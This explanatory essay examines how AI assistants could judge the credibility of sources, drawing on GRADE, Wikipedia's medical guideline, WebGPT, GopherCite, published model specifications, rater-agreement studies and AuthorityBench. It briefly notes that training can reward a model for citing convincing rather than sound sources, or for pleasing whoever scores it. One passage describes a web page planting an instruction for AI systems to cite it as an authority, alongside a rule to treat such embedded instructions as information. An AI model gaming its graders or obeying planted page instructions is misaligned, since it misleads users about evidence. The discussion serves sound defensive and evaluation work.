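2. The panel lowers the rating for serious problems: flawed studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished results, or evidence about different patients or a different question.
3. It can raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.
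4. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.
5. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, after considering its benefits, harms and costs and what patients value.

Suppose randomised trials find a sleeping pill effective, but all the patients were under 50 and could tell whether they had received it. For a user aged 80, a panel might lower the certainty of this evidence by two levels, from high to low. The reputation of the hospital that ran the trials would not affect the rating.

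Wikipedia has a guideline for its volunteer editors on sources for medical articles. It favors recent systematic reviews, medical textbooks, and guidelines from major medical bodies. It discourages relying on news reports and using single studies, especially of animals or cells, to support health claims. In active fields, editors generally look for sources from about the last five years. The guideline mostly ranks types of document, though editors still have to judge which journals and medical bodies are reputable.

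| | GRADE | Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | The evidence for one outcome | The documents that an editor might cite |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | Would probably have shown low certainty on both sides | Would have favoured WHO over early papers |
| Vaccines and autism, after November 2025 | Gives the CDC's name no weight | Favours reviews of the research, but also normally respects national health agencies |
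| Main weakness | Slow, and needs trained judgement | Slow to accept new findings |

GRADE ratings can also mislead readers. Most of the evidence on vaccines and autism is observational, so a panel might rate it only low or moderate even though the studies are very large. A worried parent could mistake that rating for doubt about vaccine safety. An assistant should explain what the studies found, not just repeat the rating.

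The most useful idea in GRADE for a specification is to separate certainty from advice. In March 2020, an assistant doing this could have said it was very uncertain about airborne spread and still recommended opening the windows. An assistant should also say how certain it is of a particular claim and why. Proper GRADE ratings take trained people a lot of work, so an assistant should look for ratings already published by panels before attempting its own.

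Wikipedia's guideline would add some quick checks, since a model can usually tell from an abstract whether a paper is a review, whether it studied humans and how old it is. These checks would stop an assistant from presenting a recent mouse study as medical advice, though in a new outbreak the assistant would need permission to mention early findings with a warning. Neither standard would help much with voting rules or evacuation routes, which have no clinical trials to grade and hardly any systematic reviews to cite.

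## From rating a page to judging evidence for a claim

An assistant's job is closer to a GRADE panel's than to a Google rater's, because it writes individual sentences and each one needs a source. Before turning the rater guidelines into a rule for that job, a developer has to separate three questions that people easily run together:

- Relevance: does the source address what the user asked?
- Attribution: does the source contain the claim that the answer credits to it?
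- Credibility: does the source deserve belief on that claim?

### Each can hold without the others

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether drinking water with meals dilutes stomach juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, says it causes no problems, while lifestyle bloggers say it hinders digestion. An assistant answering this question could pass any one of the three tests and fail the other two.

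| What the assistant cites | Relevant? | Correctly attributed? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifestyle blog about water and digestion, for a claim about ulcers that the blogger never made | Yes | No | No |
| A supplement shop's claim that its pills cure acne, quoted accurately | No | Yes | No |
| A Mayo Clinic page about kidney stones, for a claim about digestion that isn't on it | No | No | Yes, if the clinic had made the claim |

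A reader could catch all these mistakes by following the link. But if the assistant accurately quotes a blogger who thinks water hinders digestion, the reader will find the quoted sentence on a page about the right subject and may decide the answer is sound.

Neither of Google's two ratings was designed to test attribution, because an ordinary search result is a link to a page and doesn't restate what the page says. A developer who uses the ratings for an assistant has to add that test.

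Errors in attribution and credibility also compound. If an assistant reports its sources correctly 95% of the time, and the sources are right 95% of the time, the user gets a correct and properly sourced claim only about 90% of the time. That is below a 95% threshold for a drug dose. Both rates would have to be about 97.5% to meet it.

### What has to change

First, the rule has to apply to individual claims rather than to whole pages, because a page contains many claims and its author may not endorse them all. An article debunking the myth that people use only 10% of their brains has to state the myth. A rater would be right to score the article High, but an assistant that took only the sentence stating the myth would spread it with a respectable citation. So the rule has to account for who is asserting the claim and with what qualifications, such as "in mice" or "in adults under 50".

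The second change is that an assistant can't average away its mistakes as Google does by pooling ratings. If it judges each source correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 26% chance of judging all six sources behind an answer correctly.

The assistant also has to weigh its sources together. A rater can score each page without knowing what the other pages contain, but the strength of the evidence for a claim depends on how the sources are related. Copies of one report count as one source, and two separate trials provide weaker support if they share a design flaw.

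Even a set of excellent, independent pages can mislead if the assistant left out pages that contradict them. Every page in the set would deserve its High rating, so page ratings can't reveal the omission. The rule also has to require the assistant to search for evidence against its answer.

### One question and four sources

Consider a 70-year-old who asks an assistant whether magnesium tablets will stop their leg cramps at night. The search finds four pages, all invented for this example:

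- A national health agency's page, last revised three years ago, reports that a review of several trials found little or no benefit. It warns people with kidney disease not to take magnesium without medical advice.
- A randomised trial of 200 adults came out last month. Cramps fell from five a week to three in the magnesium group, and from five to four in the placebo group. A supplement manufacturer paid for it, and the researchers excluded anyone with kidney disease.
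- On a respected hospital's blog, a dietitian recommends magnesium and links to the new trial.
- In a patient forum, 40 people report that magnesium helped them, and several complain of diarrhoea.

| Source | Likely Page Quality rating | What the rater guidelines settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency page | High or Highest | A reputable publisher that agrees with expert consensus | Whether a new trial should change its conclusion |
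| New trial | High, unless the rater marks it down for departing from consensus | The authors have expertise, but their funder has an interest | How much one trial counts against a review of several |
| Hospital blog | High | A qualified author and a trusted hospital | Whether it adds any evidence to the trial |
| Patient forum | Medium or High | Suitable for experience, unsuitable for treatment advice | What 40 favourable stories are worth |

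The guidelines would help by excluding a fifth page on which a shop promised that magnesium cures cramps and cancer. They also tell the assistant to be wary of the manufacturer's money and not to rely on the forum for medical advice. But all four pages could be rated High, and three of the four favour magnesium, so an assistant that only counted highly rated pages would recommend it.

The count is misleading because the dietitian's only evidence is the trial. The forum adds very little, since people tend to try a remedy when their cramps are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. In the trial, the placebo group improved half as much as the magnesium group.

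Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the agency's review leaves a 20% chance that magnesium helps people like this user. Suppose also that, after allowing for the trial's size and funding, its result is three times as likely if magnesium works as if it doesn't. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the assistant double-counts the trial by treating the blog as a second one, it multiplies the odds by three again and gets 69%. If it also mistakenly treats the forum as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of two, it gets 82%.

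A good answer would be that earlier trials found little benefit, that one new trial paid for by a manufacturer found about one fewer cramp a week than with a placebo, and that the question isn't settled. It would cite the agency and the trial. It could cite the forum on what living with the diarrhoea is like, but the trial's records would be better evidence of how common it is. The assistant might leave out the blog, although it has the clearest explanation and a very good publisher.

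If the user then mentions kidney disease, the agency's warning should move to the top of the answer, because the trial excluded patients with kidney disease and so provides no evidence of safety for this person. The Page Quality ratings of all four pages stay the same, since the pages themselves have not changed.

### How the first citing systems instructed their raters

Developers faced some of these problems as soon as they trained models to cite web pages. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search with Bing and collect references, had the most detailed instructions of the three best-known early systems. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, asked contractors to compare two answers to the same question in these steps:

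1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is.
4. Mark how well the references support each claim and how relevant the claim is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

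This procedure separates relevance, support and trustworthiness, and works claim by claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors didn't have to research whether the claim was true, a task Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

Very little of this detail reached the model directly. For most of the project, 90% of tasks required only the final comparison. Training used only that comparison and treated "much better" the same as "better". Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, on some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. A contractor's distrust of a source could therefore affect training only if it changed which answer they preferred.

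WebGPT still gave truthful answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Nakano and colleagues credit both Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The model sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. For example, it answered a question about wishes made in dreams by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

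LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that consulted a search engine, supported its answers with a web address. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this leaves readers to find the relevant passage themselves. The paper's system, DeepMind's GopherCite, had to quote word for word from a page that Google Search had found, which made attribution much easier to check.

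GopherCite's raters judged whether an answer was plausible (a reasonable and on-topic reply) and whether it was supported. An answer counted as supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. It did not count if the rater knew it was false or needed any more information. These two criteria cover relevance and attribution, but raters did not answer a separate question about the source. The system treated all documents the search returned as trustworthy, "no matter where they come from".

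One answer shows why relevance needs its own test. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite's answer was that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation contained that claim, so the answer was supported, but it didn't explain why and was marked implausible.

### What support leaves out

Menick and colleagues tested the difference between support and truth by having raters judge GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. When raters saw the answers with their quotations, they judged 59.3% both supported and plausible. When raters instead saw the answers with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and without the quotations, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

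GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Few people would be misled by either answer. The questions were also chosen to trip models up, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

Recording each page's purpose could keep an assistant from citing a comic essay as fact, but these two pages appear to be informative descriptions of a slogan and a novel. A rater could reasonably trust both pages. The mistake was to treat the slogan and the novel's plot as claims about the world, and only checking the particular sentence would catch it.

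Menick and colleagues identify a deeper problem with requiring a quotation. Hardly anyone writes an article to say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote a source will have trouble supporting the true answer. GopherCite did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because someone had debunked that myth in print. An assistant that must always cite a source will favour claims that people have published, so it needs permission to rely on common knowledge or to say that it found no good source.

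Nakano and colleagues also worried that their training rewarded a model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if the full evidence pointed the other way. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. They expected people to disagree with some of their decisions about which sources were trustworthy, and called for research to develop criteria that are "both practical and epistemically sound".

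### What AI companies now tell their models

The public instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI give their models about sources are much less specific than WebGPT's procedure. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, lists search results among several kinds of material that Claude should evaluate with good judgement. For example, Claude might trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic doesn't explain how to recognise such a website.

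Its rule about instructions is more precise. Claude should treat any instruction inside a document or search result as information, and doesn't have to obey it. If a web page includes an instruction for AI systems to cite it as the leading authority on cramps, Claude should see that instruction as a reason to be suspicious of the page.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says models should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. These can differ, as they did in March 2020 over whether COVID-19 was airborne, and OpenAI doesn't say which should count for more.

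OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favours answering only when the model is likely enough to be right, and OpenAI asks for more caution when an error could cause real harm. But by default the model should express uncertainty in words rather than percentages, so a user can't easily tell whether "I think" means 60% or 90%.

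In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of searching the web and answering about 6.97 million, a figure that the website Worldometer derived from United Nations data. It faults an answer of 6.11 million, from the 2022 national census, as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher, and Paraguay's population can't plausibly have grown that much in three years, so the date alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI evidently wrote the example to encourage searching, which is sensible, but a rule for choosing sources would also have to consider whether Worldometer's estimate is more credible than the census.

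According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for sources because a question's premises can influence the search. In a small experiment with 60 questions, Nakano and colleagues found signs that WebGPT was more often inaccurate when a question assumed that a conspiracy theory or misconception was true.

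There are some reasons to leave "reliable" undefined. A capable model has learned a great deal about publishers and probably doesn't need a definition to choose the Mayo Clinic over a lifestyle blog, and a detailed list of good websites would soon be out of date. The vagueness matters more in disputed cases, such as the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines. Two reasonable people could apply either company's wording to that page and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is a reliable source.

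Companies may have more detailed instructions that they don't publish. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its consumer apps, the text a model receives before each conversation. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from that text. The model replied that Anthropic adds further blocks for particular features, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions isn't conclusive, but if this one is right, outsiders can't inspect the rules most relevant to judging evidence.

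The published prompt does contain one concrete source rule, which names DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki as places to send people who ask about illegal drugs. Willison found that no earlier Claude prompt on record had included links to outside websites. A rule that names sites is easy to follow and to check, but it commits Anthropic to monitoring those sites, and naming sites for every subject would be impractical.

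### Where a written standard can enter

A developer with a better standard could introduce it in the model's instructions, in its training, in a filter on search results or in tests.

Instructions take the least work, since the developer can add a paragraph to the system prompt today and change it tomorrow. The paragraph might say, for instance, that a blog post about a trial doesn't count as a second source. But the model may overlook or misapply it, especially in a long conversation, and each added rule can make the model less likely to follow the others.

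Training can make the behaviour more habitual. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution in training to create artificial examples and rank responses. WebGPT's history suggests that a careful standard can lose most of its detail in training if the reward depends on a single overall preference. Separate scores for relevance, attribution and credibility would preserve more of that detail, and rubrics adapted from Google's guidelines could supply some of these scores. But a model could learn to satisfy whoever gives the score, for example by citing a famous hospital when a less famous source has better evidence.

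A filter removes weak pages before the model writes anything. Yao and colleagues tried this on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages per question. A language model scored the pages, and only the highest-scoring ones were used to answer the question. Answers were more accurate when the model scored pages for the authority of their source rather than for relevance or usefulness.

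That is encouraging evidence for considering credibility separately, but the test favored the method because the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and deliberately mixed well-linked websites with obscure ones. They also assign authority to the publisher, mainly by counting links from other sites, regardless of what the particular page contains. In the cramps example, such a filter would probably keep the hospital blog but might discard the trial if the journal's website had few links.

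A filter can also do something gentler than discarding a page. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, describe a research agent that scores every page from 1 to 5 for relevance and, separately, for credibility. They based the scores on the CRAAP test, and their labels, CR and AAP, split its five headings into two groups. The scores determine what the agent does next:

- If the evidence is relevant and credible, it searches further among similar sources.
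- If it is relevant but not credible, it checks the claim against authoritative sources.
- If it isn't relevant but contains something important and unexpected, the agent opens a new line of enquiry.
- If it is none of these, the agent broadens its search.
- If it can't open a page, it tries another type of source, whatever the scores.

The second rule is the most useful for an assistant, because it would lead the assistant to follow up the pharmacist's anonymous forum post instead of discarding it. With the same underlying model, VeriTrace beat the strongest rival system by an average of 1.83 percentage points overall on a test of research reports. Its design has several new parts, so the improvement doesn't show how much the credibility scores contributed, and those scores still apply to whole pages.

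Tests let the developer check whether the other three methods worked, but they don't directly change an assistant's behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). When a specification requires only "reliable sources", the test writer has to decide which sources qualify, so the test becomes the standard in practice.

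A good test would change one thing at a time. For the question about cramps, a developer could copy the trial's press release onto five more websites and check that the assistant didn't become more confident. The developer could then replace the copies with a second, independent trial and check that the assistant's confidence increased.

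## How consistently people and models apply such standards

Any test of an assistant's sources depends on someone's judgement of which sources are credible, so it matters whether different raters or models agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of pages on which two raters give the same score. It flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

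kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters label the same 100 web pages as credible or not, and each calls half of them credible. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 50 pages. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose each rater calls 90 of 100 pages credible, and they again agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, so kappa is −0.11. Each rater rejected ten pages, but they rejected none of the same ones. Despite the 80% agreement rate, their ratings would not help an assistant that needs to avoid bad sources.

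Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. *Measure your rater reliability* (2026), a guide for people who build search engines, recommends a version called Fleiss's kappa for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha also works for groups, and it can count a disagreement between Medium and High as smaller than one between Lowest and Highest. On all these measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

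Some studies use Spearman's correlation, which measures only how similarly two raters order pages. A rater who always scores one step lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with them. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing how raters rank pages, but not for comparing which pages they would pass at a given threshold.

None of these numbers measures accuracy. Two raters who fall for the same fake shop agree perfectly.

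Scores can also drift as a rater works. *How pointwise evals fall apart* (2026) gives the example of a rater scoring films for the search "Rambo". The rater gives *Rambo III* five out of five, then sees *First Blood*, the original film, and has no higher score left for it. Raters who know little about a subject tend to be generous, while enthusiasts mark results down for details that most users don't care about. Comparing two results side by side, as Google often has its raters do, should reduce this drift.

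### Why raters disagreed about health pages

*Improving the Reliability of Health Information Credibility Assessments* (Fernández-Pichel, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) examines the guidelines that a research competition on health misinformation used to rate web pages as low, medium or high in credibility. Four of the researchers independently scored 12 randomly chosen health pages. Agreement between pairs of raters had a median kappa of 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum acceptable.

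The four then met to work out why they had disagreed, and found three causes:

- The guidelines had 13 unnumbered bullet points, some with several questions in them. Raters concentrated on different ones and often couldn't tell which had decided their score.
- They defined three levels of credibility but not where one ended and the next began.
- They explained credibility through ideas like trustworthiness, authoritativeness and expertise, which are just as hard to judge.

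Google's E-E-A-T relies on the same ideas, though the rater guidelines make up for some of the vagueness with a great many worked examples.

The researchers replaced the 13 points with six rules, arranged in a flowchart:

1. A scientific paper, or a page from a medical publisher, hospital, government or university, scores 2.
2. A page that is really an advertisement scores 0.
3. A page by a qualified expert scores 1.
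4. A page that cites scientific or medical sources scores 1.
5. A page scores 0 if a non-expert gives advice without references, or if it contradicts well-known medical consensus. (These are two separate rules in the same step.)

| Who rated, and with which guidelines | Median kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers, old guidelines, 12 pages | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The same people and pages, new guidelines | 0.89 | 0.88 |
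| The same people, 12 new pages, new guidelines | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| The researchers and four colleagues, new guidelines | Not reported | 0.72 |

The second row is weak evidence, because the raters had already discussed those pages at length. The last row matters most to a developer, because the four colleagues had no part in writing the rules and no medical expertise. Three had no training, and the fourth was trained in a 15-minute conversation. One of the untrained colleagues caused much of the drop, and without that person alpha was 0.82. Raters disagreed about whether a dentist's website counted as a clinic, and whether a blog post beside an invitation to book an appointment was an advert or an article by an expert.

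Raters also recorded which rule they had used. They agreed less on the rule than on the score, with an alpha for the rule of 0.77 among the researchers and 0.51 with their colleagues included. People sometimes reached the same score for different reasons. A developer who stores the rule with each score can find out which rules are causing disagreement.

The new rules produce consistent scores partly because they require an easier judgment. A government page gets the top score at the first step, before anyone considers whether it contradicts medical consensus. Raters who followed the flowchart in December 2025 would all have wrongly given the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism a 2. Nobody used the consensus rule in the study. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues accept that they can't yet say whether their labels match how credible the pages are.

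The study is small, but it gives good reason to think that non-experts can consistently identify what kind of organisation published a page. It provides much less evidence about whether they can tell when a respectable organisation has made a mistake.

### Google's raters at work

Google doesn't appear to publish figures on how often its own raters agree with each other. More information is available about their working conditions, most of it from the raters themselves.

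American raters employed through Appen, a Google vendor, earned roughly $10 to $13 an hour until January 2023, when their pay rose to $14 or $14.50, according to Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). They could work at most 26 hours a week. According to OnLabor (2024), this cap kept them from qualifying for the $15 minimum Google set for its vendors' staff. In Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a search marketer who took the job describes it as part-time work at about $15 an hour, with virtually no benefits but a great deal of training.

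Google ended its contract with Appen in March 2024. The work had been worth $83 million, about 26% of Appen's revenue, and the company had "no prior knowledge" of the decision, Vice reported. It wasn't clear at the time who would replace Appen's raters. Replacing a large group at once can make ratings less consistent, because newcomers have to learn a very long manual and haven't yet had their mistakes corrected.

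Google checks its raters closely. A 2017 Ars Technica investigation, quoted in Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017), describes "review tasks" that look like ordinary work but have right answers Google has already chosen. Raters whose answers were too far off could work only one hour a day until their scores improved. Raters also took weekly quizzes, which could last a few hours and which they said were unpaid. A rater writing in Fortune (2024) says that Google sets the time limits and decides the ratings it grades people against.

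Time pressure probably harms ratings more than low pay does. Reputation research takes several searches, and a rater with a strict time limit has good reason to skip some. The best-documented case involves raters of Google's AI answers, who do work close to what an assistant's developer would need. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, one rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and she came to question the quality of her work.

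Academic research on raters' work has focused more on power than on error rates. Paško Bilić's *Search algorithms, hidden labour and information control* (2016) argues that Google presents relevance as neutral and objective while relying on the hidden work of human raters to adapt its results to different countries. If Bilić is right, high agreement among raters may partly measure how well they have learned Google's view of relevance.

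### Where Google says its raters err

Google's internal documents are frank about raters' mistakes. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* summarises trial exhibits from 2018 and 2021 that list three problems:

- Raters may not understand technical queries.
- They can't accurately judge how popular anything is.
- They don't always pay enough attention to how recent a result is, or don't know when the user typed the query, so they undervalue fresh results.

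The first and third of these would harm an assistant most. A rater who doesn't understand a question about drug interactions can still recognise a hospital's name, so the score will tend to reflect the publisher. A rater who undervalues recent pages may prefer an agency's three-year-old review to a new trial without comparing the evidence.

Raters must also guess what the user wanted, whereas an assistant can ask. In *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), Nayak gives the example of a search for "Bank of America", where the user probably wants online banking on a desktop computer and a cash machine on a phone. He recalled a study in which about 6% of queries leaned towards phones and another 6% towards desktops.

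Another exhibit shows that a rating sample reveals little about unusual cases. Google noticed from clicks that it was ranking veterinarians' pages too low when people searched for "dr" followed by a name. Its sample of 15,000 rated queries contained a couple of relevant examples, while its click data contained about a million. A developer who tests an assistant on a few hundred rated questions will miss many problems of this kind.

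### The *Wall Street Journal*'s report

On 15 November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into how Google intervenes in its search results. Contractors told the newspaper that Google let them know which ranking it considered correct, and that they revised their ratings to match. Google replied that the article relied on "old, incomplete anecdotes", many of which predated its current policies, and gave a very inaccurate impression of how it improves search.

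Any organisation that wants consistent scores has to tell raters when they have misread the instructions, so correcting them isn't improper in itself. The review tasks described in 2017 did much the same. The *Journal*'s report doesn't show whether Google's corrections followed from the published guidelines or from preferences it had not written down.

Google's raters may agree partly because they get private feedback. If so, a developer who gives a model only the public guidelines should expect less agreement than Google gets.

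### Asking more people

Organisations can reduce disagreement by having several people rate each page. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

Researchers who test AI systems often collect three to five ratings per example. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research examined how to divide a fixed budget between more examples and more raters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports their conclusion that reliable results need at least ten raters per example. About 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well. Many examples with fewer raters each work better when only the majority verdict matters, but capturing the full range of opinion takes more raters per example.

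That range is worth recording because some disagreement isn't error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that researchers usually check a model rater by combining several human ratings into one "gold" label and counting how often the model matches it. But for many items, more than one rating is reasonable. A forum thread about colonoscopies, for example, could fairly get Medium or High. If the gold label is High, a model that answers Medium is penalised as much as one that answers Lowest, even though Medium is defensible and Lowest is not.

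### Language models as raters of news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked eight language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1. The models received only each site's address, and could answer −1 if they knew nothing about the site. Yang and Menczer compared the answers with a list that combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, researchers and rating organisations.

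The models' scores on the 3,606 sites they all rated had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts, but its chart shows every model between 0.48 and 0.58, with an average of about 0.54. The 0.59 figure seems to include the experts' perfect correlation with themselves. A later version of the study, with nine models, reports an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts.

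The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models were summarising descriptions of news outlets in their training data, much of which they probably share. A developer who polls five models therefore doesn't get five independent opinions.

Larger models were more likely to respond that they lacked information about a site, particularly an obscure one, and smaller models were more likely to give a made-up answer. Five of the eight models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A person who opened the page would be unlikely to make that mistake.

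To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites with left- or right-leaning US audiences and subtracted the experts' score from each model's, because the experts also rated left-leaning sites higher on average. Of the eight models, all except GPT-4 still favoured left-leaning sites to a statistically significant degree.

The researchers then told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. Every model favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role and right-leaning sites in the Republican role. The Independent role removed any significant bias in half the models and left a smaller liberal bias in the rest. More biased configurations also agreed less with the experts. Averaging the three roles worked about as well as using the Independent role alone, so a developer could get most of the benefit by adding one sentence to the prompt.

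The experiment suggests a risk with personalised assistants. If an assistant infers a user's politics and adopts them, two people who ask the same question could get answers from different sources without knowing it.

All eight models are more than two years old, and newer ones may well be more accurate. Shared training data would still limit what a developer can learn from agreement among the newer models.

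### AuthorityBench

Yao and colleagues, whose filtering experiment came up earlier, built a larger test of whether models can recognise authority. It has three parts:

- 10,000 web domains, with scores from 0 to 9 for PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance. PageRank gives a page credit for each link to it, and more credit if the linking page is itself important.
- 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, scored by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them.
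- The 120 questions from that filtering experiment.

One study tested five fairly small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models scored one domain at a time, compared two, or judged a whole list. They saw either the domain name alone or the name with text from the site.

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did best, reaching a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank when it scored domains in pairs from their names alone. Scoring a whole list at once worked almost as well and took much less computation.

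Adding the site's text usually made matters worse, sometimes dramatically. Close pairs, where the two PageRank scores were nearly equal, were the main exception.

| Model | Correlation with PageRank, name only | With text | Close pairs right, name only | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.29 | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 52% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 37% | 73% |
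| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 32% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 24% | 65% |

The correlations are for scoring a whole list, and the percentages are for picking the more authoritative of two domains. Qwen3-8B did badly on pairs partly because it often failed to answer in the required format. When models scored one domain at a time, the text made little difference to the two larger Qwen models, helped the smallest Qwen model, and slightly hurt the Llama models.

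Yao and colleagues think that giving a model several long texts at once dilutes its attention and draws it towards style. A simpler explanation is that a page's text contains very little information about how many other sites link to it.

### Does PageRank measure credibility or fame?

Links are some evidence of credibility. Many people who link to a page have read it and think it worth recommending, so thousands of links from medical schools are some reason to trust a hospital. But people also link to pages because they are funny, famous or outrageous.

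AuthorityBench contains good evidence that PageRank misses some kinds of authority. The website of the education department in Xinjiang, China, has a PageRank of only 2 because few sites link to it, although it is the obvious source for the department's own rules. Qwen3-32B rated its authority 9. Government sites had an average PageRank of 5.7, while Qwen3-14B's ratings of them averaged 9.0. Yao and colleagues interpret these higher ratings as good judgement by the models and the lower PageRanks as a limitation of PageRank.

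But when models scored social media sites higher than PageRank did, the researchers counted this as the models' error and attributed it to famous brand names. They are probably right both times, but they are using their own idea of authority to decide when PageRank is wrong. Some of the PageRank data also look unreliable, since Spotify, one of the best-known sites on the web, has a score of 0.

The part about films and basketball players measures fame, since its instructions to the models define authority as including "public recognition, fame, historical significance". Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of 0.90 for films, but knowing that a film is famous doesn't help an assistant decide whether to believe a claim.

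The 120 questions are more useful because the models' answers can be checked against the right ones. The models filtered pages for authority using only each page's web address, without seeing the question or the page's text. The table shows their accuracy when they answered from the top three pages.

| Model | All ten pages | Chosen for relevance | Chosen for usefulness | Chosen for authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
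| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 52% | 58% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 55% | 48% | 72% |

Choosing pages by authority improved accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points over using all ten pages. With only 120 questions, any one figure could be off by several points by chance, but accuracy improved in all five models. Choosing pages by relevance lowered accuracy in four of the five, presumably because confidently written misinformation can be highly relevant to a question.

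The mix of pages favoured this method, but the improvement doesn't depend on PageRank being a good measure of credibility, since the filter used the models' own scores. The result suggests that even small models can roughly identify which publishers to trust, and that filtering by their scores improves the answers. Between 25% and 36% of the answers were still wrong, so the method is far too inaccurate to be a standard for medical advice.

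### Sites the model has never seen

A model's training data can't include the reputation of a site that appeared after the model was trained. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, studied this problem using 60 news sites. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, rated 20 of them low, 20 medium and 20 high in credibility. Half of the 60 sites were new. The rest were well known, but the researchers used only their recent articles.

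Working from its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 put 56% of the sites in the right category. Guessing would get a third of them right, so kappa is about 0.34.

The researchers' own method got 92% right, a kappa of 0.88, without knowing the name of any site. It works like this:

1. A language model checks each article against evidence from a Google search and labels it factual, mixed or misleading.
2. The model also labels the article for political bias, propaganda and a deceptive headline.
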